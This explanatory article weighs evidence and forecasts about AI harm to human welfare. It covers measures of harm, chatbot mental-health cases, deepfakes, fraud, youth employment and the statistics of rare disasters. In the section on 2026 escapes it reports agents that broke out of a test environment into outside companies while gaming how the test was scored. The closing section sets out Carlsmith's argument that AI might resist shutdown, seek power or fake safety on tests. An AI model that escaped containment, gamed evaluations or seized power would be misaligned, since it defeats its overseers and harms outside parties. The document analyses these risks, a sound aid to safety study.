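# Will AI cause extreme harm to human welfare? The evidence, the forecasts, and how present suffering is weighed against possible catastrophe

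## What counts as harm to welfare, and when it is extreme

Widely used artificial intelligence (AI) systems have already hurt people, including through fraud, blackmail and road accidents, and some of the researchers who build such systems expect later ones to do far more harm. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) was among the critical replies arguing that such estimates are not based on data and hide the harm happening now.

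Hubinger's figure is more than eight billion deaths. Shendruk describes scammers who used deepfakes (fabricated video or audio) of Canada's prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman, and a man who blackmailed a relative with AI-generated sexual images of her. Weighing these harms against each other requires a way to measure harm to welfare, meaning how well people's lives go for them, and a threshold above which the harm is extreme. There are several ways to measure harm to welfare, and all of them leave something out.

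### Ways of counting harm

Deaths are the easiest harm to count, because most countries register them and people can usually agree afterwards whether a disaster killed fifty people. But a death toll leaves out injury, grief and fear, and it gives a death at age 5 the same weight as a death at 95.

Health economists account for age at death by counting years of healthy life lost. Someone who dies at 40 and would otherwise have lived in good health to 80 loses 40 years. Years of illness are weighted from 0, for full health, to 1, for a state as bad as death, so someone who lives for ten years with depression weighted at 0.3 loses three years. About thirteen such cases of depression count as much as that one death. The weights come from surveys in which people compare states of health, so a different survey could change that number.

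Money is a convenient measure of harm because losses can be added up, and police forces and insurers already record them. But a dollar matters more to some people than to others. Saeri, Graham and colleagues faced this problem in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), when they asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks from AI. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The experts used a five-step scale, which the research group MIT FutureTech has published in full. A loss of between $10,000 and $1 million is rated "minor". The 86-year-old's loss would get that rating, and so would the same loss to a large bank, which would hardly notice it. The next step, "substantial", covers losses of $1 million to $100 million, or 1 to 99 deaths. Two hundred people who each lose a job paying $50,000 a year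 would together lose $10 million in a year, which is enough to reach that step.

Rights have no natural unit of measurement. Someone the state watches all day and bars from voting may lose neither health nor income. The Delphi scale describes such harms in words, and its top level puts a worldwide loss of privacy and the complete abolition of rights on a par with more than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues concede that the levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm, and that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

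Researchers can also ask people how their lives are going. They usually use the Cantril ladder, named after the psychologist Hadley Cantril. People imagine a ladder whose bottom step, 0, is the worst possible life for them and whose top step, 10, is the best, and say which step they are on. In principle, the answer reflects everything that matters to the person, including things missing from official records. Researchers can then add up changes across people and time, so a hundred people who each drop one step for a year lose as much in total as fifty who each drop two steps for a year. But people get used to bad circumstances, and a 6 in one country may not mean the same as a 6 in another. Surveys also leave out people who have died, so the average rises if the most miserable people die.

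Suffering and death don't always occur together. Suppose that every government on earth set up a total surveillance state and the average answer on the ladder fell from 5.5 to 3, while hospitals and harvests carried on as before. A forecaster who counted only deaths would record no harm, but with eight billion people, the loss would total 20 billion steps on the ladder every year. If everyone instead died in their sleep one night, hardly anyone would suffer. The loss would be the years those people would otherwise have lived (320 billion, if each had 40 left on average) and, on some ethical views, the lives of everyone who would have been born later.

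Real disasters would seldom kill people without also making them suffer, and an engineered plague that killed most of humanity would cause a great deal of suffering. Still, "AI will cause severe suffering" and "AI will kill everyone" are different claims, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the other.

### Where the main studies draw the line

Researchers define a catastrophe as an event above a stated threshold of harm, but their thresholds differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has run two of the most important projects here, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP repeatedly surveys experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two. The institute's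 *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the panel's round of May and June 2026. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed researchers who have published at leading AI conferences since 2016. It published its fourth round in September 2026 using answers collected in December 2024, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports.

| Study and event | Threshold of harm | Deadline |
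|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP: major harm event | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | End of 2050 |
| Saeri and colleagues, Delphi study: catastrophic harm | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale harm to such things as democracy or privacy | Late 2030 |
| LEAP and XPT: global catastrophe | Within some five-year span, over 10% of those living when it began are dead | 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
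| XPT: human extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people left alive | 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
| AI Impacts, general question: extinction or disempowerment | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species | None |

Ten per cent of humanity is now more than 800 million people. The Second World War killed about 3% of the people then alive, so it would not have counted as a global catastrophe under the 10% threshold. A single train crash caused by an AI system could pass the 50-death threshold.

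Journalists often compare numbers from different rows. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) set one group's forecast about the death of most of humanity by 2200 next to another's about the death of 10% by 2100. It quoted the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who took the wide spread of predictions as a sign that forecasters are clueless. Forecasters may be clueless, but some of the spread arises because the two groups answered different questions.

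Two of the thresholds can be met by either deaths or monetary losses, which implies an exchange rate between the two. For LEAP, 50 deaths count the same as $100 billion, or $2 billion a death. For the Delphi study, a million deaths count the same as $100 billion, or $100,000 a death. A cyberattack that destroyed $100 billion and killed nobody would therefore meet both thresholds, while a chemical leak that killed 10,000 people and did little other damage would easily meet LEAP's but fall short of the Delphi study's by a factor of a hundred. The Delphi scale also has no category for financial losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, since it puts losses of $100 million to $10 billion under "severe" and losses of $100 billion or more under "catastrophic". The nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime that the FBI counted in 2025, with or without AI, falls in that gap.

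Harm made up of many small losses is also hard to classify, because LEAP's question is about an event. If AI-assisted fraudsters took $1,000 from each of 100 million people, the damage would total $100 billion, but a forecaster could reasonably doubt that this was one event. The Delphi experts rated all the harm from a given risk over five years, which suits slow damage better.

The AI Impacts question, as reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), covers extinction and "similarly permanent and severe" disempowerment, meaning a loss of human power. Portfolio rightly warns against treating the answers as the chance of extinction alone. A researcher who expects machines to run the world while people live in comfort without a say could give the same answer as one who expects everybody to die. People in the field also informally exchange figures for "P(doom)",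 the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad, and they use this term even more loosely. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some speakers mean literal extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

The thresholds in the table don't measure how people would feel or how they would rate their own lives. The Delphi scale comes closest, with columns for rights, privacy and discrimination, but it has none for distress. Forecasts built on these thresholds are therefore only indirect evidence about suffering.

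### How likely, how bad, and how much attention

The September dispute also conflated three questions: how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, and how much attention it deserves. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) cites Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, who calls predictions of extinction "prophecies" because they rest on assumptions that nobody can test. His objection is about likelihood, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar one in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. The column also criticises the warnings for distracting from job losses and the environmental damage of data centres, which is a point about attention. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, likewise dismisses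 the forecast of extinction within five years and says that constant talk of it has made existing harms worse.

Someone can accept one of these points and reject another. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% may still want governments to spend money on preventing it, because the loss would be so great. Another may put the chance at 20% but prefer to spend the money on victims of fraud, believing that nothing useful can be done about extinction yet. How much attention a harm deserves depends on its size and likelihood, but also on whether anyone can reduce it, what that would cost, and how many people are already trying. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts separate questions about how severe each risk was, who was most vulnerable to it and who was responsible for dealing with it.

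Defenders of the warnings also confuse whether the warnings are sincere with whether they distract from nearer harms. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers the charge that companies warn of extinction to distract from nearer harms by pointing out that many researchers with no company affiliation share the worry. This is decent evidence that the warnings are sincere, but sincere warnings can still crowd out other news, and it would take experiments to find out whether they do.

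### Reading the probabilities

Suppose five researchers put the chance of some disaster at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 64%. The median is the middle answer, 5%, and the mean is the sum divided by five, 16%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives similar figures for the general question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. If the most worried of the five researchers changed her answer from 64% to 99%, the median would stay at 5% but the mean would rise to 23%. The median is therefore a better guide to what a typical member of the group thinks, because the mean gives more weight to a worried minority. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the "median expert" for LEAP, while Saeri and colleagues report means, so the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable even where the thresholds are similar.

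A conditional forecast is a probability given on the assumption that something else happens. LEAP's members gave some of their forecasts twice, once for a world of slow progress, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and once for a world of rapid progress, in which by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. If a forecaster gives a disaster a 10% chance if progress is rapid and 1% if it is not, and thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, her overall forecast is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1%, or 2.8%. Quoting her 10% without the condition would make her forecast look more than three times as high as it is.

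Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over the possibilities. A fault that is certain to kill 1,000 people has an expected toll of 1,000. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10 million deaths has an expected toll of 10,000, ten times as much, although 999 times out of 1,000 nobody dies. The second case is a tail risk, an unlikely outcome whose harm is so large that it can account for most of the expected total. Saeri and colleagues note that ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to rank risks in roughly this way, by impact weighted by likelihood. But the ranking can change with the probability estimate. If the true chance of the 10 million deaths is one in 100,000, the expected toll drops to 100, less than that of the certain fault, and very few people can tell a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-100,000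 chance just by thinking about it.

The usual way to judge whose small probabilities to trust is to check calibration, which is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 200 events, about 20 should occur. If 60 do, her estimates were too low. The test works only when everyone can agree on whether the event happened and by when. Harford (2026) recounts in *The problem with P(doom)* that the psychologist Philip Tetlock insisted for this reason that forecasters tie their predictions to an objective measure and a deadline.

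Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036, but Shendruk restated this as a chance of more than 10% by 2030, and The Irish Times did much the same. The earlier date may have come from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic. According to the Los Angeles Times, he had written that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean only about a 4% chance by the end of 2030.

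Even a precise deadline is not much use in a forecast of extinction, because nobody would be left to confirm that the forecast was right. Saeri and colleagues say their own percentages, which concern much smaller disasters, summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. Harford describes a new project that partly addresses the problem by having AI systems forecast AI-caused losses, ranging from a thousand lives or a billion pounds up to 10% of the world's population. People will be able to see whether the smaller losses happen, and they might learn something about the larger ones from the results.

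## What the record of deployed AI shows about harm to people

Most of the harm linked to AI systems in ordinary use has happened to people one at a time, and nobody keeps a full count. Companies, hospitals, courts and statistical offices each record part of it. Their records vary in quality, and very few show how the same people would have fared without AI.

### Chatbots and people in crisis

The largest numbers come from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to the chatbot. Some people fall into more than one group. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users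 in mental distress* applied the first two percentages to the 800 million people who then used ChatGPT every week, and got 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning or intent and 560,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania. With a billion weekly users, the numbers would be 1.5 million and 700,000.

The number of people ChatGPT harms in a week could be very different from 1.5 million. One reason is that OpenAI's detection system, as the company warns, flags some people who are in no danger. Suppose that 0.05% of a billion users, or 500,000 people, really are planning suicide, and that the system finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. It would then flag 450,000 people correctly and about a million wrongly, or roughly 0.15% of users in total. These error rates are made up, but they show how a share of 0.15% could be three times too high even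 if the system misjudges very few users.

Even a perfect count would lack a comparison group. People planned suicide long before chatbots existed, and many people in distress now seek out a chatbot. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites surveys in which between 24% and 48.7% of users turned to chatbots for mental health. The net number harmed is the number of these users who came to harm minus the number who would have done so without the chatbot. Nobody has measured this difference, which would be negative if chatbots talk more people out of suicide than into it.

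The chatbot's answers are more informative. OpenAI judged that its updated model responded as intended in 91% of a set of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose hard cases on purpose, so 9% is not the failure rate in everyday use, which the post doesn't give. If that rate were only 1%, 15,000 of the 1.5 million people would get a bad answer each week. The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI also differed on what counts as a bad answer, agreeing with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

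Hospital notes are closer to evidence of harm, because a clinician has seen the patient. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for AI-related words in the notes of patients with a psychotic disorder and read the matching notes. In 28 patients, or 0.013% of the total, chatbot use seemed to have made psychosis worse. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode. The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in three.

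Aarhus University's *New research* describes a similar search in Denmark, which found that 38 of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients seemed to have been worse off for using a chatbot. This is 0.07%, five times Vanderbilt's share, but the Danish researchers also counted suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and mania. Worsening delusions accounted for 11 of the 38 cases, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. That is 0.02% of the patients, close to Vanderbilt's share.

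Both searches probably missed many cases, since they could find only patients who mentioned a chatbot to a clinician who then wrote it down. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish research, calls his cases the tip of the iceberg. But the chatbot may have had no influence in some of the cases they did find, because a person who is becoming manic may talk to a chatbot all night just as they might ring their friends all night. Bergson and colleagues say their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07%, but the comparison is weak because their figure is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's is a share of all users in one week.

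Individual cases give a better idea of how a chatbot might harm someone. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. Drugs had brought on the episode, so the chatbot was at most one cause among several. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, concludes that such reports can suggest a mechanism but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

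Lawsuits may reveal more, because lawyers can obtain whole conversations. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* lists suits against OpenAI over several deaths, including the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI denies this and blames his misuse of the product. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* covers an October 2026 suit over Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old with epilepsy who died after she stopped taking her medicine, allegedly on a schedule from ChatGPT. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said the model involved is no longer available. No court has ruled on the case. Eight US states have also sued over harm to users, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026).

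Families sue only if they suspect the chatbot and can find a lawyer, so the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of the number of deaths. But Wan's case shows a gap in OpenAI's percentages, because someone who asks how to cut down a prescription would probably not be counted in any of the three groups.

### Loneliness, dependence and relief

Researchers can get around the missing comparison with a randomised trial. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

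By the end of the trial, participants were on average very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less with other people. But everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the results can't show that ChatGPT caused these changes. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes.

In one randomized study, people who spent more time with a chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But the researchers did not randomly assign how much time people spent, so someone having a bad month could well have chatted for longer because of it. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, with a maximum of about 28. The differences between randomly assigned groups were small and mixed. People assigned to personal topics ended up lonelier than those who could talk about anything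 (a coefficient of 0.03, with loneliness scored from 1 to 4), but less dependent on the chatbot. Four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI.

Other experiments found short-term benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot than before it, and less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that AI companions relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another experiment it covers, people who texted a randomly assigned person every day became less lonely than people who texted a chatbot, but the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage. The review also cites a six-week study in which students given a wellness chatbot reported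 better well-being than students without one.

Chatbots could bring relief over a week and still do harm over a year. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use of chatbots for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. This is the longest study here and the most worrying, but it is not an experiment, and people whose friendships are already fading may turn to a chatbot for company. Nearly two thirds of the original group also did not take the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction works only if their model of who drops out is right.

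A long trial with a proper control group would help a great deal. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) notes that only one comparable earlier study had a control group, and that people in that group kept using AI and the internet as usual.

The evidence of benefit has similar gaps. The scoping review mentions early systematic reviews that found potential for chatbots as clinical tools, and some of the Danish patients used chatbots to understand their symptoms or feel less alone. Fang and colleagues cite research suggesting that chatbots can help prevent suicide. But people whom a chatbot dissuades from suicide have no reason to sue and may never see a clinician, so lawsuits and hospital notes will rarely include them.

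### Deepfakes, fraud and automated decisions

Surveys miss the many victims of sexual deepfakes who never find out that the images exist. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach et al., 2024) reports a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said they had been victims. In a country with 50 million adults, that share would be 1.1 million people. The survey predates the image generators in use today, and it depends on people reporting something humiliating to a stranger. A single image can cause years of distress without any death or large financial loss, so this kind of harm would barely count toward most of the thresholds that forecasters use.

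Fraud losses can be counted in dollars, but the share due to AI is unknown. The FBI's total for cyber-enabled crime rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, whose panel expects losses to keep rising. The increase followed ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022, but the total includes plenty of crime that needs no AI, and it also rises when more victims come forward. If AI caused half of the increase, it accounted for about $5 billion of the 2025 losses, and if it caused a tenth, about $1 billion. Victims often can't help settle this, because someone who hears her grandson's voice on the phone may never learn whether it came from a computer or a human impostor.

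Saeri and colleagues state in passing that privacy violations, discriminatory outputs and deepfake fraud harm people daily. This claim is hard to dispute, but it doesn't quantify the harm.

Wrongful decisions by automated systems tend to come to light when there are enough victims to cause a scandal. Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian government scheme known as Robodebt raised unlawful welfare debts against more than 400,000 people. A royal commission into the scheme heard from families who blamed it for suicides. But Robodebt mostly worked by averaging a person's yearly income across fortnights and comparing the result with what they had reported each fortnight. A clerk could do that by hand, so it's debatable whether Robodebt belongs in a record of harm from AI.

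Errors in face recognition have led to wrongful arrests. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he did not commit, because software had wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a shop's security video. He spent about 30 hours in custody. Human witnesses also misidentify people, so a fair assessment would have to compare how many wrongful arrests the software caused with how many it prevented.

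### Young people looking for work

The best data are on employment, though economists still disagree about what they show. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 to compare 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI, such as software development, with people of the same age in less exposed ones. Employment in the highly exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in the less exposed ones. A year earlier the gap was 15%.

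The 19% figure is the gap in employment between young workers in occupations exposed to AI and those in other occupations, not the share who lost their jobs. Since November 2022, employment had fallen by about 11% in the first group and risen by about 10% in the second. If both groups started at 100, they would now stand at 89 and 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. Most of the change seems to have come from companies hiring fewer young people, with little change in how many left. The study found no widespread job displacement across the economy and no similar gap for experienced workers. In occupations where AI mostly assists people, employment was flat or rising.

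It is unclear whether AI caused the gap. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the research, the three economists call their results descriptive. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms or adjust for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, it is larger in their sample than in national surveys, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used.

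The economist David Deming blames remote work for the fall in junior hiring. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), he says the fall began about six months before ChatGPT came out. The New York Fed found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs people can do from home. Jobs done at a computer are often both easy to do from home and exposed to AI, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

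*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026. It used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, and compared summers with summers because many graduates enter the job market every June. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 was 7.3% (Reporter.gr, *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;*), within the 6.3% to 7.8% range of summer averages since 2022 (TechRadar, *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*). Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant rise in 2026.

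Both results can be right, because a computer science graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a café instead is missing from a software firm's payroll but isn't unemployed. A US Census Bureau study suggests that some graduates are in roughly this position. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates from the most AI-exposed subjects and that their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. An effect is also easier to miss in a household survey, which includes far fewer young graduates than the payroll data.

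The evidence therefore fits a moderate loss for some young people better than mass unemployment or no effect. None of these studies measured how satisfied the graduates were with their lives. A 13% pay cut might do much more harm to a graduate with large debts than to one without them.

### What incident databases count

A database of AI incidents can't reliably be used to add up these harms, because a single entry may cover one person or many. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers news reports of AI incidents. One entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), covers the Danish search of psychiatric records, which found 38 patients with apparent harm. One wrongful arrest might also make up a single entry. According to the entry on the Danish search, which carries an AI-generated summary, chatbot use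 directly led to worsening mental health and even suicides, but the Danish researchers said that they had not documented a direct causal relationship.

The number of entries therefore counts the stories that journalists published and the monitor picked up. If AI harmed 1,000 people a year and 5% of the cases reached the news, the database would gain 50 entries a year. If journalists became more interested and reported 15%, it would gain 150, even though no more people had been harmed. Østergaard similarly thinks that mentions of harmful chatbot use in his hospital records rose partly because staff had become more aware of the technology.

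Growth in use makes the number of database entries even harder to interpret. If entries tripled while the use of AI grew fivefold, harm per use would have fallen by 40%, assuming the press reported the same share of cases throughout. But the total would still have tripled, which would matter to a government deciding how many victims to help, while someone deciding whether to use a chatbot would care more about the rate. A database can't supply either figure unless somebody also measures how many cases go unreported. It is more useful for discovering types of harm and working out how they happened.

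### The escapes of 2026

Some of the most alarming incidents of 2026 did little visible harm to people. They involved AI agents, systems that can carry out long computer tasks without step-by-step instructions. In July, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites, including a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

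These incidents are not publicly known to have killed or injured anyone, or to have caused anyone to lose their savings or go without medical treatment. The organisations had to spend money and staff time investigating the intrusions and securing their systems. A break-in can also expose private information, even if no one misuses it. On the scale that Saeri and colleagues used, harms like these would probably fall on the lower steps, many thousands of times below a catastrophe.

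People who see the escapes as a warning point out that nobody had told the agents to attack outsiders. METR, which tests AI systems, examined the July attack and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. So a real break-in can happen without any hostile aim, and a more capable agent with an equally trivial aim might break into the computer systems of a hospital or a power company.

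The reassuring interpretation is that companies run tests to find failures, and these tests found some. The victims recovered, OpenAI paused some of its training while it added safeguards, and other developers could learn from the published reports. Criminals also often break into companies, usually with worse intentions.

The July case only partly fits this account. The failure was contained, but OpenAI, which was running the test, did not catch it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely source until 20 July.

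The risk of disaster from escaped AI agents depends on how often agents escape and how often an escape leads to disaster. Suppose that agents escape ten times a year. If one escape in 100 leads to disaster, the chance of a disaster is nearly 10% a year. If one in 100,000 does, the chance is about 0.01%. Airlines can learn from near misses because they have many of them and a long record of crashes to compare them with. The AI incidents of 2026 give a rough minimum for how often agents escape, since companies may not have noticed or disclosed every case, but almost no information about how often an escape would end in disaster.

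### What a record without disasters can show

No AI system has caused anything close to a global catastrophe, which seems somewhat reassuring. Statisticians have a simple way to work out how much reassurance a record with no disasters justifies. Suppose the probability of disaster is p in every trial and the trials are independent. The chance of no disasters in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound, because at any higher value of p, a record with no disasters would have been less than 5% likely.

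For large n, the answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is called the rule of three. A surgeon who has done 300 operations of one kind without a death can be fairly confident that the risk is below 1%. She would need 3,000 operations without a death to be equally confident that it is below 0.1%.

ChatGPT has been available for about four years. If each year is a trial, then n is 4, which is too small for the rule to be accurate, but the exact upper bound is 53% a year. So four years without a disaster are compatible with a yearly risk of about one in two. Few people believe the risk is that high, but the record alone can't rule it out, so anyone who thinks it is lower must have other reasons. It would take about 300 years without a disaster to bring the bound down to 1%.

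If the next four years have as many conversations as the last four, the upper bound on the chance of at least one disaster in that time is 95%, whatever we count as a trial. Counting conversations gives a far larger n and a tiny risk per conversation, but that risk then applies to correspondingly more future trials.

The rule also assumes that p stays the same, but AI systems change every year, and a year with an old model is not a trial of a new one. Suppose that the risk was 0.5% in the first year and then tripled annually, to 1.5%, 4.5% and 13.5%. There would be an 81% chance of getting through all four years without a disaster, even though the risk in the fifth year would be about 40%. Present harms could also raise the risk without any improvement in AI if, as some people argue, they weaken the institutions that would prevent larger ones. The risk could instead fall. OpenAI removed GPT-4o,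 the model in Wan's case, from the consumer version of ChatGPT in February 2026, and its replacements may be safer.

Conversations with AI are also not independent trials. Millions of people use copies of the same model, so a flaw that appears in one conversation may appear in many others on the same day. A million conversations with one model may give much less information about rare failures than a million conversations with different models.

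An average taken from a short record can also be far too low when a few events cause most of the harm. Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed. Most terrorist attacks kill few people or none, but those of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000. If a technology killed 100 people in 99 years out of 100 and a million in the remaining year, its average toll would be about 10,100 deaths a year. Someone who watched it for four years would have a 96% chance of missing the year with a million deaths, and would then estimate the average at 100.

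In some heavy-tailed patterns, even a long list of incidents can miss most of the expected deaths. Suppose that the chance of an incident killing at least x people is 1/x, so that one incident in ten kills at least 10 people and one in a hundred kills at least 100. Incidents that kill between 10 and 100 people are then ten times rarer than those that kill between 1 and 10, but they are also about ten times as deadly. Each tenfold range therefore adds the same amount to the expected number of deaths, and there are almost ten such ranges between one death and the eight billion people alive. The worst of 1,000 incidents would typically kill roughly 1,000 people, so the list would cover about three of the ten ranges and miss about 70% of the expected deaths.

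Nobody knows whether rare disasters will account for most of the harm from AI. A few years of lawsuits, hospital notes and break-ins aren't enough to tell, because the worst losses would also be the least likely to have happened yet.

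## Arguments that the harm will be extreme, and the replies

We can't tell from a few years of use how likely an AI disaster is, so people who expect one have to argue from what more capable AI could do. They describe four main routes to extreme harm: people might lose control of AI systems, people might deliberately use them to kill, institutions might gradually stop serving people, or a small group might take most of the power and income. The argument for each route depends on several premises, and a good reply is usually an objection to only one or two of them.

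### Losing control of AI systems

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, wrote one of the most explicit versions of this argument. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he split it into six premises about the years up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each if the earlier ones hold.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as research, strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would work in practice. (65%)

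Carlsmith's doubt here was mostly about the pace of progress, and the events of 2026 bear on this premise more than on any other. Anthropic reported that in August its AI systems did 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier (Chan, Winter and colleagues, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2026). A sceptic can reply that software research is unusually easy to automate, because a computer can run the code and check the result, so success at it doesn't establish skill at politics or war.

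2. There are strong incentives to build such systems. (80%)

The main reply was that collections of specialised tools, with no plans of their own, might do the same work. That reply is weaker now that companies sell AI agents and use AI to write most of their own code.

3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to release anyway. (40%)

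*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) lays out the usual reasoning for expecting extreme harm. People struggle to specify exactly what they want, as King Midas found when his wish turned his food to gold. An AI system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has more resources, so a system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to resist being shut down.

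But a system with a reason to seek power may still not seek it. Carlsmith thinks that training systems against visible power-seeking might do much to prevent it, and that ordinary tests would catch many failures. A dangerous system could pass the tests by pretending to be safe, which he considers possible but a fairly specific behaviour. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face are evidence that a system may still attack outsiders after training. They are weaker evidence of a drive for power, since METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

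4. Some of these systems, once in use, seek power in ways that together do more than $1 trillion of damage. (65%)

This is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid a mistake of that size. Carlsmith also expects smaller failures to come first and make people more cautious. He still thinks the premise is more likely true than false, because many developers would have such systems, some would be careless, and the careful ones would feel pressure to keep up.

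5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone. (40%)

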